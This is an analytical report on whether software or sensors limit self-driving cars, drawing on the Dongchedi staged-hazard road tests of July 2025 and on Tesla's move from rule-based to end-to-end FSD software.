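# Software or hardware: what limits self-driving cars

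## The claim, the cars and the terms needed to test it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Sensors detect the surroundings, and software on the car's computer turns their data into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers disagree about which sensors the car needs. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, combines cameras with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The carmaker Tesla uses only cameras.

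In Chinese road tests in July 2025, Teslas coped with staged hazards that many cars with lidar and radar as well as cameras did not. A common explanation is that software now limits self-driving, because sensors and computers have become good enough and cheap enough. The history of driverless taxis seems to count against this. Waymo has offered rides with nobody at the wheel since 2020, according to Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis*, and its cars carry many sensors. Tesla opened its taxi pilot in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car.

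### Who is responsible for the driving

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch the road and is responsible for the driving. This report uses "driver assistance" to mean Level 2. At Level 3 the human can look away in limited conditions but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no human driver within set areas and conditions. A Level 5 car would be able to drive on any road and in any weather that a person could manage.

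Product names are a poor guide to a system's level of automation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. In early 2024 the company added "Supervised" to the name, a combination that Andrew Miller calls an oxymoron in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. In March 2026 the Chinese carmaker Xpeng presented VLA 2.0 as its first version designed for full autonomy, but the small print of the announcement describes a supervised system (Xpeng, 2026).

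When its software fails, FSD can sound an alarm and leave the problem to the driver, but a car with no driver has to slow down and stop safely by itself. According to Understanding AI, this is usually easy at 20 miles per hour in a city and much harder at 70 on a freeway. Engineers therefore count takeovers, the moments when a human supervisor overrides the system. One independent evaluation of FSD version 12.5, which Understanding AI cited in October 2024, found a takeover every 13 miles. In June 2025, Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* put FSD at a few hundred miles between critical takeovers and the requirement for Level 4 at tens of thousands, a gap of roughly a hundredfold. The two FSD figures do not show a trend, because the later one leaves out harmless takeovers.

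### What the sensors measure

A camera is a passive sensor, meaning it records light that arrives from elsewhere. It captures colour, lettering, brake lights and traffic signals, which no other sensor on the car can read, but it does not measure distance. Software has to infer distance, for instance from how an object shifts and grows between frames. In the mid-1990s, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns used this approach to drive two Mercedes sedans on European motorways. Miller writes that Dickmanns's system needed several frames to locate another car, so a driver who cut in sharply could defeat it. Modern neural networks still have to infer distance, though they do it far better.

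Lidar and radar are active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. Lidar sends laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the echoes. Waymo (2026) values lidar's centimetre-scale accuracy around opening car doors, cyclists and pedestrians. Radar sends radio waves and measures distance and speed directly. Its picture is coarser, but it works well in rain and snow. Ultrasonic sensors use sound in a similar way over a few metres, mostly for parking. All of these devices together make up the sensor suite. The case for active sensors is mainly that cameras perform worst in glare, fog and darkness.

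### What the computer and the software do

The on-board computer must always turn all this data into a driving command within milliseconds, without help from a distant data centre. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a liquid-cooled computer with two halves that normally share the work, either of which can take over if the other has a fault. A driver-assistance computer needs less redundancy because the driver is the backup. Makers state peak computing power in TOPS, trillions of simple arithmetic operations per second. The useful rate is lower because a car must process data as it arrives and cannot save up large batches for efficiency. That rate limits the size of the neural network the car can run in time, so a network that does well in the laboratory may be too large to use on the road.

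The driving stack is all of the software that drives the car. In a modular stack, engineers split this software into separate parts, usually for perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist eleven metres ahead moving at four metres per second. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and planning picks a path that avoids them all and obeys the traffic rules. The parts pass data through hand-designed interfaces, where engineers can inspect it and often trace a mistake to one part. But the planner never receives anything that the list has no entry for, and each new situation adds more hand-written planning rules. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, predicted in 2019 that Tesla's hand-written rules would soon plateau.

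In an end-to-end stack, one jointly trained neural network goes from sensor data to a planned path or to the controls themselves. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output fits examples of good driving. It uses errors in the final path to adjust even the layers that process the images, so those layers learn to preserve whatever matters for driving, including things no engineer thought to list. However, joint training makes it hard to tell which part caused a mistake. The two designs can overlap: Waymo has networks for perception, prediction and planning but trains them as one system, according to Understanding AI. Its networks also take in lidar and radar data, so an end-to-end system need not rely on cameras alone. Xpeng introduced an end-to-end model in May 2024, according to its annual report (Xpeng, 2026), three months before it revealed the vision system that let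 it drop lidar.

### Rare events

A rare event, or edge case, is a situation so uncommon that a system's training data contains few or no examples of it. Together, these situations are called the long tail. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, gave Understanding AI examples from freeways: mattresses falling off the car in front, riders coming off their motorcycles and pedestrians crossing. Each is unlikely on any one trip. A motorist who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 77 years, but a fleet that covers millions of miles a week, as Waymo's does, would meet one every week. A driverless fleet therefore depends on generalisation, which means acting correctly in situations that differ from the training data.

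Rare events are easy to confuse with bad visibility, but the two need different remedies. A mattress on the road is rare, but in clear daylight it appears in the camera image, and whether the car brakes depends on the software. Fog is common, so a company can collect plenty of recordings of it, but no amount of them will make a pedestrian hidden by fog visible to the camera. The hard cases, such as an odd object in poor light, combine both problems.

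### What a bottleneck is

The inputs to driving competence are the sensors, the on-board computer and the software, which includes the training data and training method. The bottleneck is the input whose improvement would raise competence most for its cost if the others stayed the same. It is the input *i* with the largest ratio Δ*Q*ᵢ/Δ*K*ᵢ, where Δ*Q*ᵢ is the gain in competence and Δ*K*ᵢ is the cost of the improvement.

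For example, suppose a car needs 100 takeovers in 10,000 miles, 90 because the software misjudges a clearly visible scene and 10 because glare blinds the cameras. Suppose also that every improvement costs the same. Glare-proof sensors would raise the average distance between takeovers from 100 miles to 111, while halving the software's mistakes would raise it to 182, so software is the bottleneck. Now suppose several years of software work cut the 90 mistakes to 5. The car averages 667 miles between takeovers, and glare causes two thirds of the remaining takeovers. Glare-proof sensors would now raise the distance to 2,000 miles, while perfect software would raise it only to 1,000, so the sensors have become the bottleneck even though they haven't changed.

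So the bottleneck depends on the car and the standard of performance it has to meet. Software could limit driver assistance, where a few hundred miles between takeovers is respectable, while sensors could limit a driverless taxi, which has to go tens of thousands. The bottleneck can also change over time. Dickmanns had cameras that were, in Miller's account, reasonably fit for his purpose, but he had too little computing power to process what they recorded.

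### Three claims that sound like one

Someone who says that software is now the limit may mean any of three things:

1. **The price of hardware no longer limits.** Companies can afford the sensors and computers that the job needs.
2. **The information from the sensors no longer limits.** The data already contain what a good driver would need, and failures come from what the software does with them.
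3. **The on-board computer no longer limits.** The computers already in the cars could run software good enough for the job.

Each can be true without the others. For example, lidar might become cheap and still supply information that cameras lack. Cameras might also supply enough information while the car's computer is too small to run the network that could use it.

Self-driving equipment has become much cheaper since the first city-driving prototypes. Boss, the modified Chevrolet that won a Pentagon-sponsored contest in a mock city in 2007, carried more than $250,000 worth of sensors, not counting the computers that filled its trunk. Miller estimates that a Waymo car may still have carried over $100,000 of sensors and computing equipment in 2019, against perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's cameras and computer. Waymo now says that lidar costs have fallen greatly over five years, helped by the spread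 of lidar into consumer cars. Companies keep the exact figures secret. Cheaper equipment can also improve the software, because it puts more cars on the road to record driving. By Miller's figures, Tesla had gathered over a billion miles by 2019 through cars with its Autopilot system, and Waymo about 10 million. Tesla counted on that difference to give it the better network.

Tesla's vice-president for AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in early 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and that the cameras already have enough information, in remarks reproduced by the financial site Finviz. Dolgov replied in a talk that same year that camera-only systems can "approximately match" a human driver and no more, as reported in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. The two men disagree less than it appears,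 since Dolgov grants that people drive with their eyes. They disagree about whether matching a human driver is good enough for a driverless car, which more camera data cannot settle.

The makers' own conduct supports the claim about the computer least. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has acknowledged that cars with HW3, an older generation of Tesla's on-board computer, may not be capable of unsupervised driving. Waymo has raised its computing power twentyfold in eight years and expects demand to keep growing. Xpeng's driverless-taxi prototype, the GX, has up to four of the company's Turing chips, and Xpeng advertises 3,000 TOPS for it. Companies do sometimes install more computing power than they need. But an AI problem is not necessarily just a software problem, because better AI has often meant a larger network, which needs a more powerful computer.

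### Karpathy and Krafcik

The best-known statement of the software view comes from Karpathy. In the September 2024 No Priors episode *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy*, he said he thought Tesla was ahead of Waymo despite appearances. "Tesla has a software problem. Waymo has a hardware problem", he said, and he considered software problems much easier. Understanding AI takes him to mean that Tesla already has millions of cars on the road, which could all become driverless with an update once the software is good enough, while Waymo must build its fleet car by car.

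On that reading, Waymo's "hardware problem" concerns price and production and is no criticism of its sensors. Karpathy's claim about Tesla assumes more, because a software update can make existing cars driverless only if their cameras supply enough information and their computers can run the finished network. Understanding AI raises a different objection, that Tesla would also have to build depots and hire people to clean, charge and repair its taxis, which a software update can't provide. The word "easier" is also open to question. A carmaker can buy a larger fleet on a fairly predictable schedule, but Musk's repeated forecasts since 2016 that full autonomy was less than two years off suggest that software progress is much harder to schedule.

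Karpathy sounded more cautious in 2025. In June he told an audience of AI founders that he had taken a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in 2013. It needed no intervention, and he had concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, he said, "we haven't actually solved the problem", and even Waymo's apparently driverless cars relied on many people working remotely. He remarked that software is tricky. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, he described progress as a march of nines, in which going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability takes as much work as going from 90 to 99. He expected self-driving to succeed and still thought Tesla's approach was more scalable, but he no longer suggested that the remaining problem was easy.

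John Krafcik defends the opposite position. He ran Waymo from 2015 to 2021 and, according to CES's *John Krafcik*, now sits on the board of Rivian, a carmaker that competes with Tesla, so he is no more neutral than Karpathy. In January 2026 he told the trade paper Automotive News that a car like Tesla's has "a really bad case of myopia", in comments reported by Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026). Such a car has seven 5-megapixel cameras, he said, all but one of them wide-angle, and spreading the pixels so widely leaves an effective eyesight of about 20/60 or 20/70. (A person with 20/60 vision must stand 20 feet from a sign that normal eyes can read at 60.)

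The arithmetic is roughly right. A 5-megapixel image in the usual 4:3 format is about 2,600 pixels wide, which gives 20 pixels per degree over a 130-degree field of view. Normal sight resolves detail of about a sixtieth of a degree, so the camera is a third as sharp, or 20/60. This supports using better cameras, but not adding lidar. Waymo's newest cameras have 17 megapixels, which would give about 37 pixels per degree over the same angle, and Waymo says they cost about the same as a traditional automotive camera.

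Krafcik's other point is harder to address with software. He argues that lidar and radar supply a different kind of measurement, and that a car with both as well as cameras is "truly superhuman". Electrek adds that no amount of computing can fix a camera blinded by the sun or covered in mud, which is hard to dispute. But Krafcik did not say how many of a Tesla's failures happen when a camera is obstructed in this way and how many happen when the cameras had a clear view.

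### The hardware of five cars

The sensors on these cars differ greatly, and most of the differences are in the same direction. Discussions of the cars often describe their sensors as similar, which they are when compared with the prototypes of 2007.

| Car | Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Ultrasonic | On-board computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with AI4 | 8 | none | none | none | Tesla's AI4, successor to HW3 |
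| Xpeng P7+ | 12 | none | 3 | 12 | 508 TOPS from two Nvidia chips; up to 750 TOPS in the 2026 European version |
| Aito M9 with Huawei's driving system | yes | yes | yes | yes | Huawei's own |
| Li Auto L9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | Nvidia chips in the 2025 version |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 | none listed | over 1,000 TOPS in custom chips, plus other processors |

Huawei and Li Auto have changed their sensors between model years, so this report lists the kinds of sensor on their cars but not the number. The Tesla count of eight cameras comes from Miller, though Krafcik counts seven. Waymo's sensor counts come from Waymo (2024), which also lists an array of microphones for detecting sirens.

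The P7+ has no lidar, but it does have radars and ultrasonic sensors, so the common label "camera-only" is inaccurate. Xpeng advertises 27 sensors, which ArenaEV breaks down into the cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors in the table. The P7+ is the Chinese car closest to Tesla's approach, yet it has 15 active sensors that a Tesla doesn't have. The Aito, the Li Auto and the Waymo add lidar.

The computing figures are less reliable than the sensor counts, so ranking the cars by TOPS would mean very little. Brussels Motor Show's *European premiere* gives 750 TOPS for the European P7+, which matches Xpeng's figure of 3,000 for the four chips in the GX. But Xpeng's March 2026 announcement gives the same Turing chip up to 2,250 TOPS of "effective" computing power, three times as much, without explaining what "effective" means. Waymo's figure covers only the chips that process raw sensor data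 and run some of the networks.

### How to read a comparison

Self-driving cars differ in many ways at once, so a comparison is more informative the more of those differences it holds fixed. The Pentagon's desert races provide an early example. In 2004 a modified Humvee named Sandstorm, equipped with cameras, lidar, radar and GPS, got further than any rival but covered only 7.4 miles. The next year Stanley, a modified Volkswagen that also used cameras, lidar and radar, drove the whole 132-mile course. Miller credits Stanley's success to its ability to fuse the sensor data into one consistent model of the surroundings. The comparison only suggests that software made the difference, because the vehicle, the team and the course changed along with the software, and Sandstorm's run ended with its undercarriage stuck on a rock.

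It also matters which car drives better. If a car with lidar drives worse than one without, something else in the software, training data or computer outweighed any benefit from the extra sensors. The lidar may still have helped, since the car might have driven even worse without it. If the car with lidar drives better, the cause could be its sensors, its software or both, and the result alone doesn't show which.

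The Chinese road tests put different cars in front of the same hazards, so they can reveal gaps in competence but not their causes. Tesla's change from written rules to one neural network reached cars already on the road, so their hardware stayed fixed. Laboratory experiments can go further and vary only the training. Tesla cars with its two generations of computer differ mainly in computing power, though the cameras improved too. Tests in fog, glare and darkness vary the information reaching the sensors. Xpeng, Huawei and Li Auto changed software and sensors in the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to their progress. When Tesla brought its system to China, the cars stayed much the same but the roads were unfamiliar. Waymo's and Tesla's taxis differ in sensors, computers, maps, software and how much risk each company accepts before it takes the human out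 of the car.

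## The Chinese road tests of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car site backed by the internet company ByteDance, released the results of two driver-assistance tests. It had closed public roads, staged accidents on them and sent in cars from more than 20 brands with their systems switched on. It used public roads rather than a racetrack because some makers let certain functions run only on public roads or highways, as Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* explains.

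Driver assistance was already a sensitive subject in China. In March a Xiaomi SU7 using an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) had been in a fatal crash, and in April the industry ministry had told carmakers to stop exaggerating in their advertising. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that the state broadcaster CCTV first presented the footage as a joint production with Dongchedi, then edited its post to credit Dongchedi alone. TechNode names both CCTV and Dongchedi as the testers.

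### Six hazards on a closed highway

Dongchedi rented 15 kilometres of highway for the first test, according to Driving Enthusiast's *EPIC FAIL* (2025). The 36 cars drove at around 120 km/h, by the account in Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests*, and in most scenarios other vehicles drove close by. The hazards came in this order:

1. The car in front darts into another lane and reveals a stopped car. Traffic on the left leaves little room to swerve.
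2. Temporary roadworks close the lane at short notice, so the car has to merge.
3. At night, roadworks force a merge while a parked truck juts into the lane that remains open.
4. At night, an unlit car stands across two lanes as if it had just crashed.
5. A vehicle joins from a ramp and cuts straight across into the left lane, where a guardrail prevents the car from dodging.
6. A dummy wild boar runs across the road.

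ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 runs, or 24 per cent. Fifteen models passed none of their runs. Some hazards were much harder than others. Luo gives a pass rate of 47 per cent for the truck at the night-time roadworks. If all 36 cars attempted it, that would be 17 cars, or more than a third of all the passes. Only the Tesla Model X avoided the boar.

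| Car | Hazards passed | Hazards attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Tesla Model X | 5 | 6 |
| Aito M9 | 3 | 6 |
| Luxeed R7 | 3 | 6 |
| Denza Z9GT | 3 | 6 |
| Xpeng G6 | 3 | 6 |
| Aito M7 | 2 | 5 |
| Aito M8 | 1 | 6 |
| Li Auto L6 | 1 | 6 |
| Xiaomi SU7 | 1 | 5 |
| Leapmotor C10 | 0 | 5 |
| Xpeng P7+ | 0 | 4 |

These scores are from Visor, except that Visor lists five attempts for the Aito M8 and Electrek lists six. The number of attempts varies because collisions put some cars out of action (the Mercedes C-Class lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar) and because Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand for some of the harder hazards. Tesla's Model X failed the second scenario by driving into the well-marked roadworks, and its Model 3 failed the boar test, where it recognised the boar but did not slow down in time.

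### Nine hazards in the city

Dongchedi tested 26 of the cars in the city, always at low speeds, by day and in good weather. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* describes the two sites, a huge roundabout with confusing lane markings and a road through the centre. At the roundabout, the cars had to enter past a stopped vehicle that hid an oncoming one, then move left through a line of traffic to reach the exit. On the road, two scooters stopped to let four children cross, and the children ran out in front of the car. A broken-down car with a warning triangle stood further on.

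The other site had a long straight and several junctions without traffic lights. The test there began with a plain U-turn. Next, an oncoming car turned left across the test car's path, at an angle where the windscreen pillar would hide it from a human driver. A parked car then reversed into the lane, and a scooter left a group and moved in front of the test car. The last hazard was a sharp left turn with a scooter crossing the junction and a pedestrian on the far side.

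The cars passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44 per cent. Tesla's Model X came first with eight passes out of nine, followed by two cars with Huawei's driving system, the Luxeed R7 and the Avatr 12. The Tesla Model 3 passed only five, behind several Chinese cars, and both Teslas clipped the reversing car. Toyota's bZ3X, an electric car that sells for about ¥140,000, passed seven. When Electrek averaged the scores by brand, Avatr and Aito were roughly level with Tesla. The Wey Lanshan was among the worst in the city, though it had come third on the highway, according to *Real-World ADAS Tests On Chinese Highways And Urban Roads* (Keran, 2025).

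A pass required more than avoiding a collision. For example, every car avoided the broken-down vehicle on the roundabout, but the Model 3 still failed that hazard. Luo reports an average pass rate of 35.74 per cent over all 15 scenarios. Adding up the runs gives 147 passes in 416, or 35.3 per cent. The difference could come from averaging the pass rates of the scenarios instead of pooling the runs.

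### Failing to see and failing to decide

A car can collide with an obstacle because its sensors never registered it, which is a hardware failure, or because its software misread good data or chose a bad response. Viewers can't always tell from road video which of the two software errors occurred, but they can often see that the car had detected something.

Swerving is the clearest example. Many cars on the highway steered towards the next lane before braking, even with another vehicle beside them, then had to swing back and had too little distance left to stop. Visor describes a few that did not try to brake and aimed for tiny gaps. These were mostly bad decisions, because a car that swerves around an obstacle has detected it. Some cars may also have missed the vehicle beside them, but they had sensors facing that way.

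In the scenario with the stopped car, the Xiaomi SU7 signalled that its automatic emergency braking had started. Then it stopped slowing down for a few moments, braked again and crashed. The sensors had evidently detected the obstacle. Perhaps the software briefly lost track of it, or two parts of it gave conflicting commands. Electrek adds that some cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier emergency braking tests did worse here with driver assistance on. Their sensors had been good enough for them to stop in the earlier tests, though those hazards may have been easier.

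The same scenario shows how a bad driving decision can look like a sensor failure. Neither a camera nor a lidar can see through the car in front, so the stopped car becomes visible only when the car in front moves away. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres a second and needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A car following one second behind has about half that distance. Dongchedi's driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely, and the software sets the following distance.

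The Leapmotor C10's crash is harder to classify. The car has lidar, yet it drove straight into the back of a truck at night. Lidar supplies its own light and a truck is a large target, so the sensor almost certainly picked up echoes from it. The software probably either did not treat the echoes as an obstacle or did not act on them. Shao Mingfeng, an executive at the carmaker Voyah, which did not take part, said the tests had exposed an industry-wide weakness in recognising non-standard obstacles, which would be a fault in the perception software.

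Many of the failures in the city tests were plainly bad decisions. Six cars missed their exit from the roundabout and kept driving in circles. The Denza Z9 ran over a child dummy and carried on, and several other cars also failed to stop after a collision. Eleven of the 26 cars, including the Xpeng P7+, hit the child dummies that ran out. Other cars detected the dummies early, slowed down as a precaution and stopped in time. The hidden left-turning vehicle should have been easy to handle, because a car's cameras are not behind the windscreen pillar as a driver's eyes are, but many cars did not give way.

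Even without a comparison between brands, the Teslas' results support the view that cameras supplied enough information. Each Tesla failed only one highway hazard, which the other passed, so together they passed all six, including the two at night. In the city, the Model X passed every hazard except the reversing car. Using only cameras, the Teslas therefore passed 14 of the 15 hazards at least once. This does not show that they would pass every time, and Dongchedi ran no tests in rain or fog, where Electrek expects lidar and radar to have an advantage.

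### What one run per hazard can prove

Dongchedi promoted the highway test with the figure of 216 crashes, which is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios. The cars made only 183 runs and passed 44, so there were at most 139 crashes, and probably fewer, since a car could fail without hitting anything. Notebookcheck's *Tesla beats Chinese FSD competitors despite training restrictions or LiDAR* reported 216 as the actual number of crashes and added that none involved the Model X, although it had driven into the roadworks.

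A gap between two cars in this test is weak evidence that one is better. The Tesla Model X passed five of its six runs and the Aito M9 passed three of six. If the two cars were really equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large in the Tesla's favour would be about 0.27 by Fisher's exact test. Together they had eight passes in twelve runs, and of the 924 ways to split those runs into two sets of six, 252 put five or more of the passes in the first set. To have a good chance of telling a car that passes five times in six from one that passes half the time, Dongchedi would have needed about 30 runs from each.

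The results within single brands support the same conclusion. Aito's top model, the M9, passed three of six hazards, the M8 one of six, and the cheaper M7 two of five. The M7 passed the roadworks with the truck, which the M9 failed. Visor concludes from such differences that software tuning plays a massive role, while Electrek suspects that some systems had a good or bad day. Electrek's explanation fits the numbers better, because if the M9 and M8 were equally good, a lead at least this large for the M9 would also have a probability of 0.27.

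Pooling the cars gives a much firmer result. On the highway, the two Teslas passed 10 of 12 runs (83 per cent), while all the other cars together passed 34 of 171 (20 per cent). If every run had the same chance of success, a gap this large would occur about once in 80,000 tries. Missing runs don't explain the gap, because the other cars would have reached only 33 per cent even if they had passed all 33 runs they did not make. In the city the gap was smaller. The Teslas passed 13 of 18 runs (72 per cent) and the other cars 90 of 215 (42 per cent), a gap with a probability of about 0.012 under the same assumption.

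These probabilities are too small because the runs were not independent. The two Teslas presumably shared most of their software, and so did the various cars with Huawei's system. A stricter test would count each brand once, and with more than 20 brands on the highway, Tesla's chance of coming first by luck alone would be a little under one in 20. That is still reasonable evidence that Tesla's cars were better at these hazards. But the Teslas passed 10 of only 12 runs, so their true pass rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent.

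Pooling the results also cannot show why the Teslas did better, because the other 34 cars differed from them in software, sensors, computers, training data and brakes. The most useful comparison is with the Xpeng P7+, which has radars but, like a Tesla, no lidar. It passed none of its four highway hazards, while a Tesla passed five of six. If the two cars were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 0.024. So the Teslas clearly didn't do well because they lacked lidar, and the difference between them and the Xpeng probably came from something other than the choice of sensors, possibly the software or the computer that runs it.

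Critics doubted that the cars had faced the same test. ChinaEVHome reports complaints that Dongchedi had changed the speed and the following distance from model to model, and Luo mentions allegations of human interference and blocked sensors. Even a small change in speed could affect the result, because with the same hard braking a car needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 70 from 120. Dongchedi insisted that it had used standard conditions and allowed each car one attempt per hazard. But Electrek reports that the Model 3 drove into the bicycle lane at the entrance to the roundabout and then made a second attempt. Electrek does not list that hazard among the car's failures, so the car seems to have passed on the second attempt.

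Dongchedi also did not control the software versions. Both Teslas were 2023 models, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025), and Electrek thinks they may have been running different versions of FSD, although it doubts that one update would make much difference. Li Nan, a former executive at the phone maker Meizu, defended the method, arguing that nobody can control every variable on a real road and that an "unfair" test may be closer to what drivers experience. That is a fair defence of the test as a warning to drivers, but not as a way to find out why the cars performed differently.

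Dongchedi claimed less for its tests than many viewers did. It said it had not meant to rank, promote or discredit any brand, and that the results applied only to the scenarios it had staged. On 24 July, after a backlash, it complained that people were misusing its videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*. By then, people were already using the scores to rank brands. Musk reposted them the next day and pointed out that Tesla had come top without local training data. Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president, said the company did not care about rankings.

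### Lu Guangquan's objection

Dongchedi interviewed Lu Guangquan of Beihang University in Beijing for both videos, and he blamed the way the systems learn. He said that a learned model collects experience and "knows how to drive but not why". Extremely rare dangerous situations do not appear in any training data, so the systems have not learned to handle them. He thought rule-based models would provide stronger failsafes, because engineers can find and correct a faulty rule.

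The boar result fits this explanation well. Few training sets can contain many boars on highways, and only one car avoided the boar. A written rule to brake for any solid object in the lane would not need an example of a boar. But a shortage of examples cannot be the only cause of the failures, because 62 per cent of the cars also failed the test with a scooter that changed lanes. Scooters are everywhere in Chinese cities, so the makers should have had plenty of recordings of them.

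For common situations, Lu argued instead that a network also learns the bad habits in its data. If the recorded drivers often fail to yield to cars already on a roundabout, he said, the model learns to do the same. The city test produced a lot of such behaviour, with cars cutting across lane lines at the last moment, pushing in front of others and stopping on pedestrian crossings. One car would have collected six penalty points at a single junction, half the number at which a Chinese driver loses their licence.

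Dongchedi did not compare rule-based systems with learned ones, so its tests don't establish whether written rules would have done better. The Teslas that did best on the highway use a learned system. Engineers also have to anticipate a danger before they can write a rule for it. Adding a simple emergency rule to a learned system avoids part of that problem, but the Xiaomi's interrupted braking shows that the rule and the learned system have to work together properly. Lu proposed changing the software and did not ask for more sensors.

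### Tests with newer software

Nobody appears to have repeated Dongchedi's staged hazards with 2026 software. The later Chinese tests mostly measure ordinary driving. In September 2025 the brokerage Soochow Securities (东吴证券, 2025) drove ten cars around Shanghai and recorded the software version of each, including FSD 13.2 in a Model 3 and Huawei's ADS 4.0.0. It used two methods because each has a flaw. In the first, nearly 50 people drove a fixed route during the same hours, which kept the traffic comparable, but the drivers and judges differed from car to car. In the second, a smaller team kept the same safety driver and judge for every car, but the traffic differed.

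Chinese cars took the first six places in a benchmark by the consultancy P3 in April 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). A car with Huawei's newer ADS 4.1 came first with 4.46 points out of 5, followed by the Xpeng P7 and the Li Auto i8. This suggests that the Chinese systems had become good at everyday driving, but one cannot tell from a high score how a car would respond to an unlit wreck at night. In August, *凤凰车研所｜无广实测！问/鹏/理/迪/米/蔚/尚/氪/奔 9车辅助驾驶深度体验* (枫叶群舞Puzza, 2026) presented a test of nine rented cars over 44 kilometres of evening rush-hour traffic, with 20 checkpoints. The test did not include a Tesla, and the testers deliberately named no winner.

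According to 快科技's *从“卷开城数量”到“卷胡同* (2026), the Chinese makers no longer differed noticeably on highways by October 2026, and testers had moved on to narrow alleys, old interchanges and underground car parks. The article partly advertises a Voyah with four lidars, so its judgement deserves some caution. Its highway comparison also concerns normal driving, which the cars Dongchedi tested in 2025 could presumably manage too, but most of them failed when something went wrong in front of them.

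Safety agencies have tested driver assistance more formally, but they score different things. In June 2025, a month before Dongchedi's results, the European crash-test body Euro NCAP judged the Tesla Model S one of the weaker cars (*Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, 2025). Euro NCAP grades how well a system keeps the driver involved as well as how it backs the driver up, so a car that avoids obstacles skilfully can still score badly. The American road-safety agency, NHTSA, has since added pass-or-fail tests of driver assistance. According to its announcement, a version of the 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first vehicle to pass (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle to Pass...*).

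*IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026), from the South-East Asian safety body ASEAN NCAP, would be a better starting point for a fair repeat of the Dongchedi test. It specifies the shape of the road, including the radius of its curves (250 or 500 metres). It requires good weather and uniform daylight for most runs, and has separate scenarios for night and rain.

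## Tesla's change from written rules to one neural network in the same cars

Tesla's updates separate the effects of software and hardware better than Dongchedi's tests do, because since early 2024 the company has replaced the driving software in cars already on the road without changing their cameras or computers. If a car drives much better after such an update, its hardware was not the main thing limiting it before.

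### From version 11 to version 15

FSD version 11, which most owners had in 2023, was a modular stack that used neural networks for perception but still relied on hand-written code for most of the planning. In a keynote at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Elluswamy (2023) described the networks that identified which space around the car was occupied, where the lanes ran and what other objects were doing.

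Version 12, the first end-to-end version, reached owners in early 2024. According to Understanding AI, Musk had written that a new control network would "drop >300k lines of C++ code by ~2 orders of magnitude", which would leave about 3,000 lines. At first the network drove only in cities. The same cars used written rules on highways until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

Version 13 followed in December 2024 and version 14 in October 2025, both with the end-to-end design. Tesla began releasing version 15 on 21 November 2026. According to the Chinese news service 网通社 (2026), its network has about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from about 1 billion in the previous network. Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD v15 startet* that only recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada have it so far. In *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x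 Safety Claim*, Faisal (2026) expects a wider release in December.

The hardware stayed fixed for only some of these steps. Both HW3 and AI4 cars went from version 11 to version 12. Version 13 ran only on AI4, and in April 2026 HW3 owners were still waiting for a reduced version 14, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026). An AI4 car built at the start of 2024 could run every version from 12 to 14, so it provides the best controlled comparison in this case. Version 15 will extend that comparison once it reaches the older AI4 cars.

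### How the network drives

The fullest public account of the system comes from three talks by Elluswamy. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), given in October at the computer-vision conference ICCV, describes one large network that takes in raw video and outputs the car's next action. The network also receives the navigation route, sound, and the car's speed and other motion measurements. The cars have seven or eight cameras depending on the model, which may be why Krafcik and Miller give different counts.

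Eight 5-megapixel cameras that record 36 frames a second produce about 43 billion pixels in 30 seconds. Elluswamy uses 30 seconds as an example of how much past video the network might need, for instance to determine which car reached a junction first. He puts the input at roughly two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its data, so each token would cover about 20 pixels. The output is roughly two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking.

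Almost all of what the network does is compress its input. A vision encoder turns the camera images into a much shorter set of numbers that describes the scene. Later layers combine these numbers across cameras and over time, add the route and the car's motion, and produce an action. Tesla has not published the design of these layers. Elluswamy says the hard part is discarding the right information, because with so much input the network can easily learn a false connection. For example, it might learn to brake when tree branches shake if branches happened to be shaking in the clips where drivers braked.

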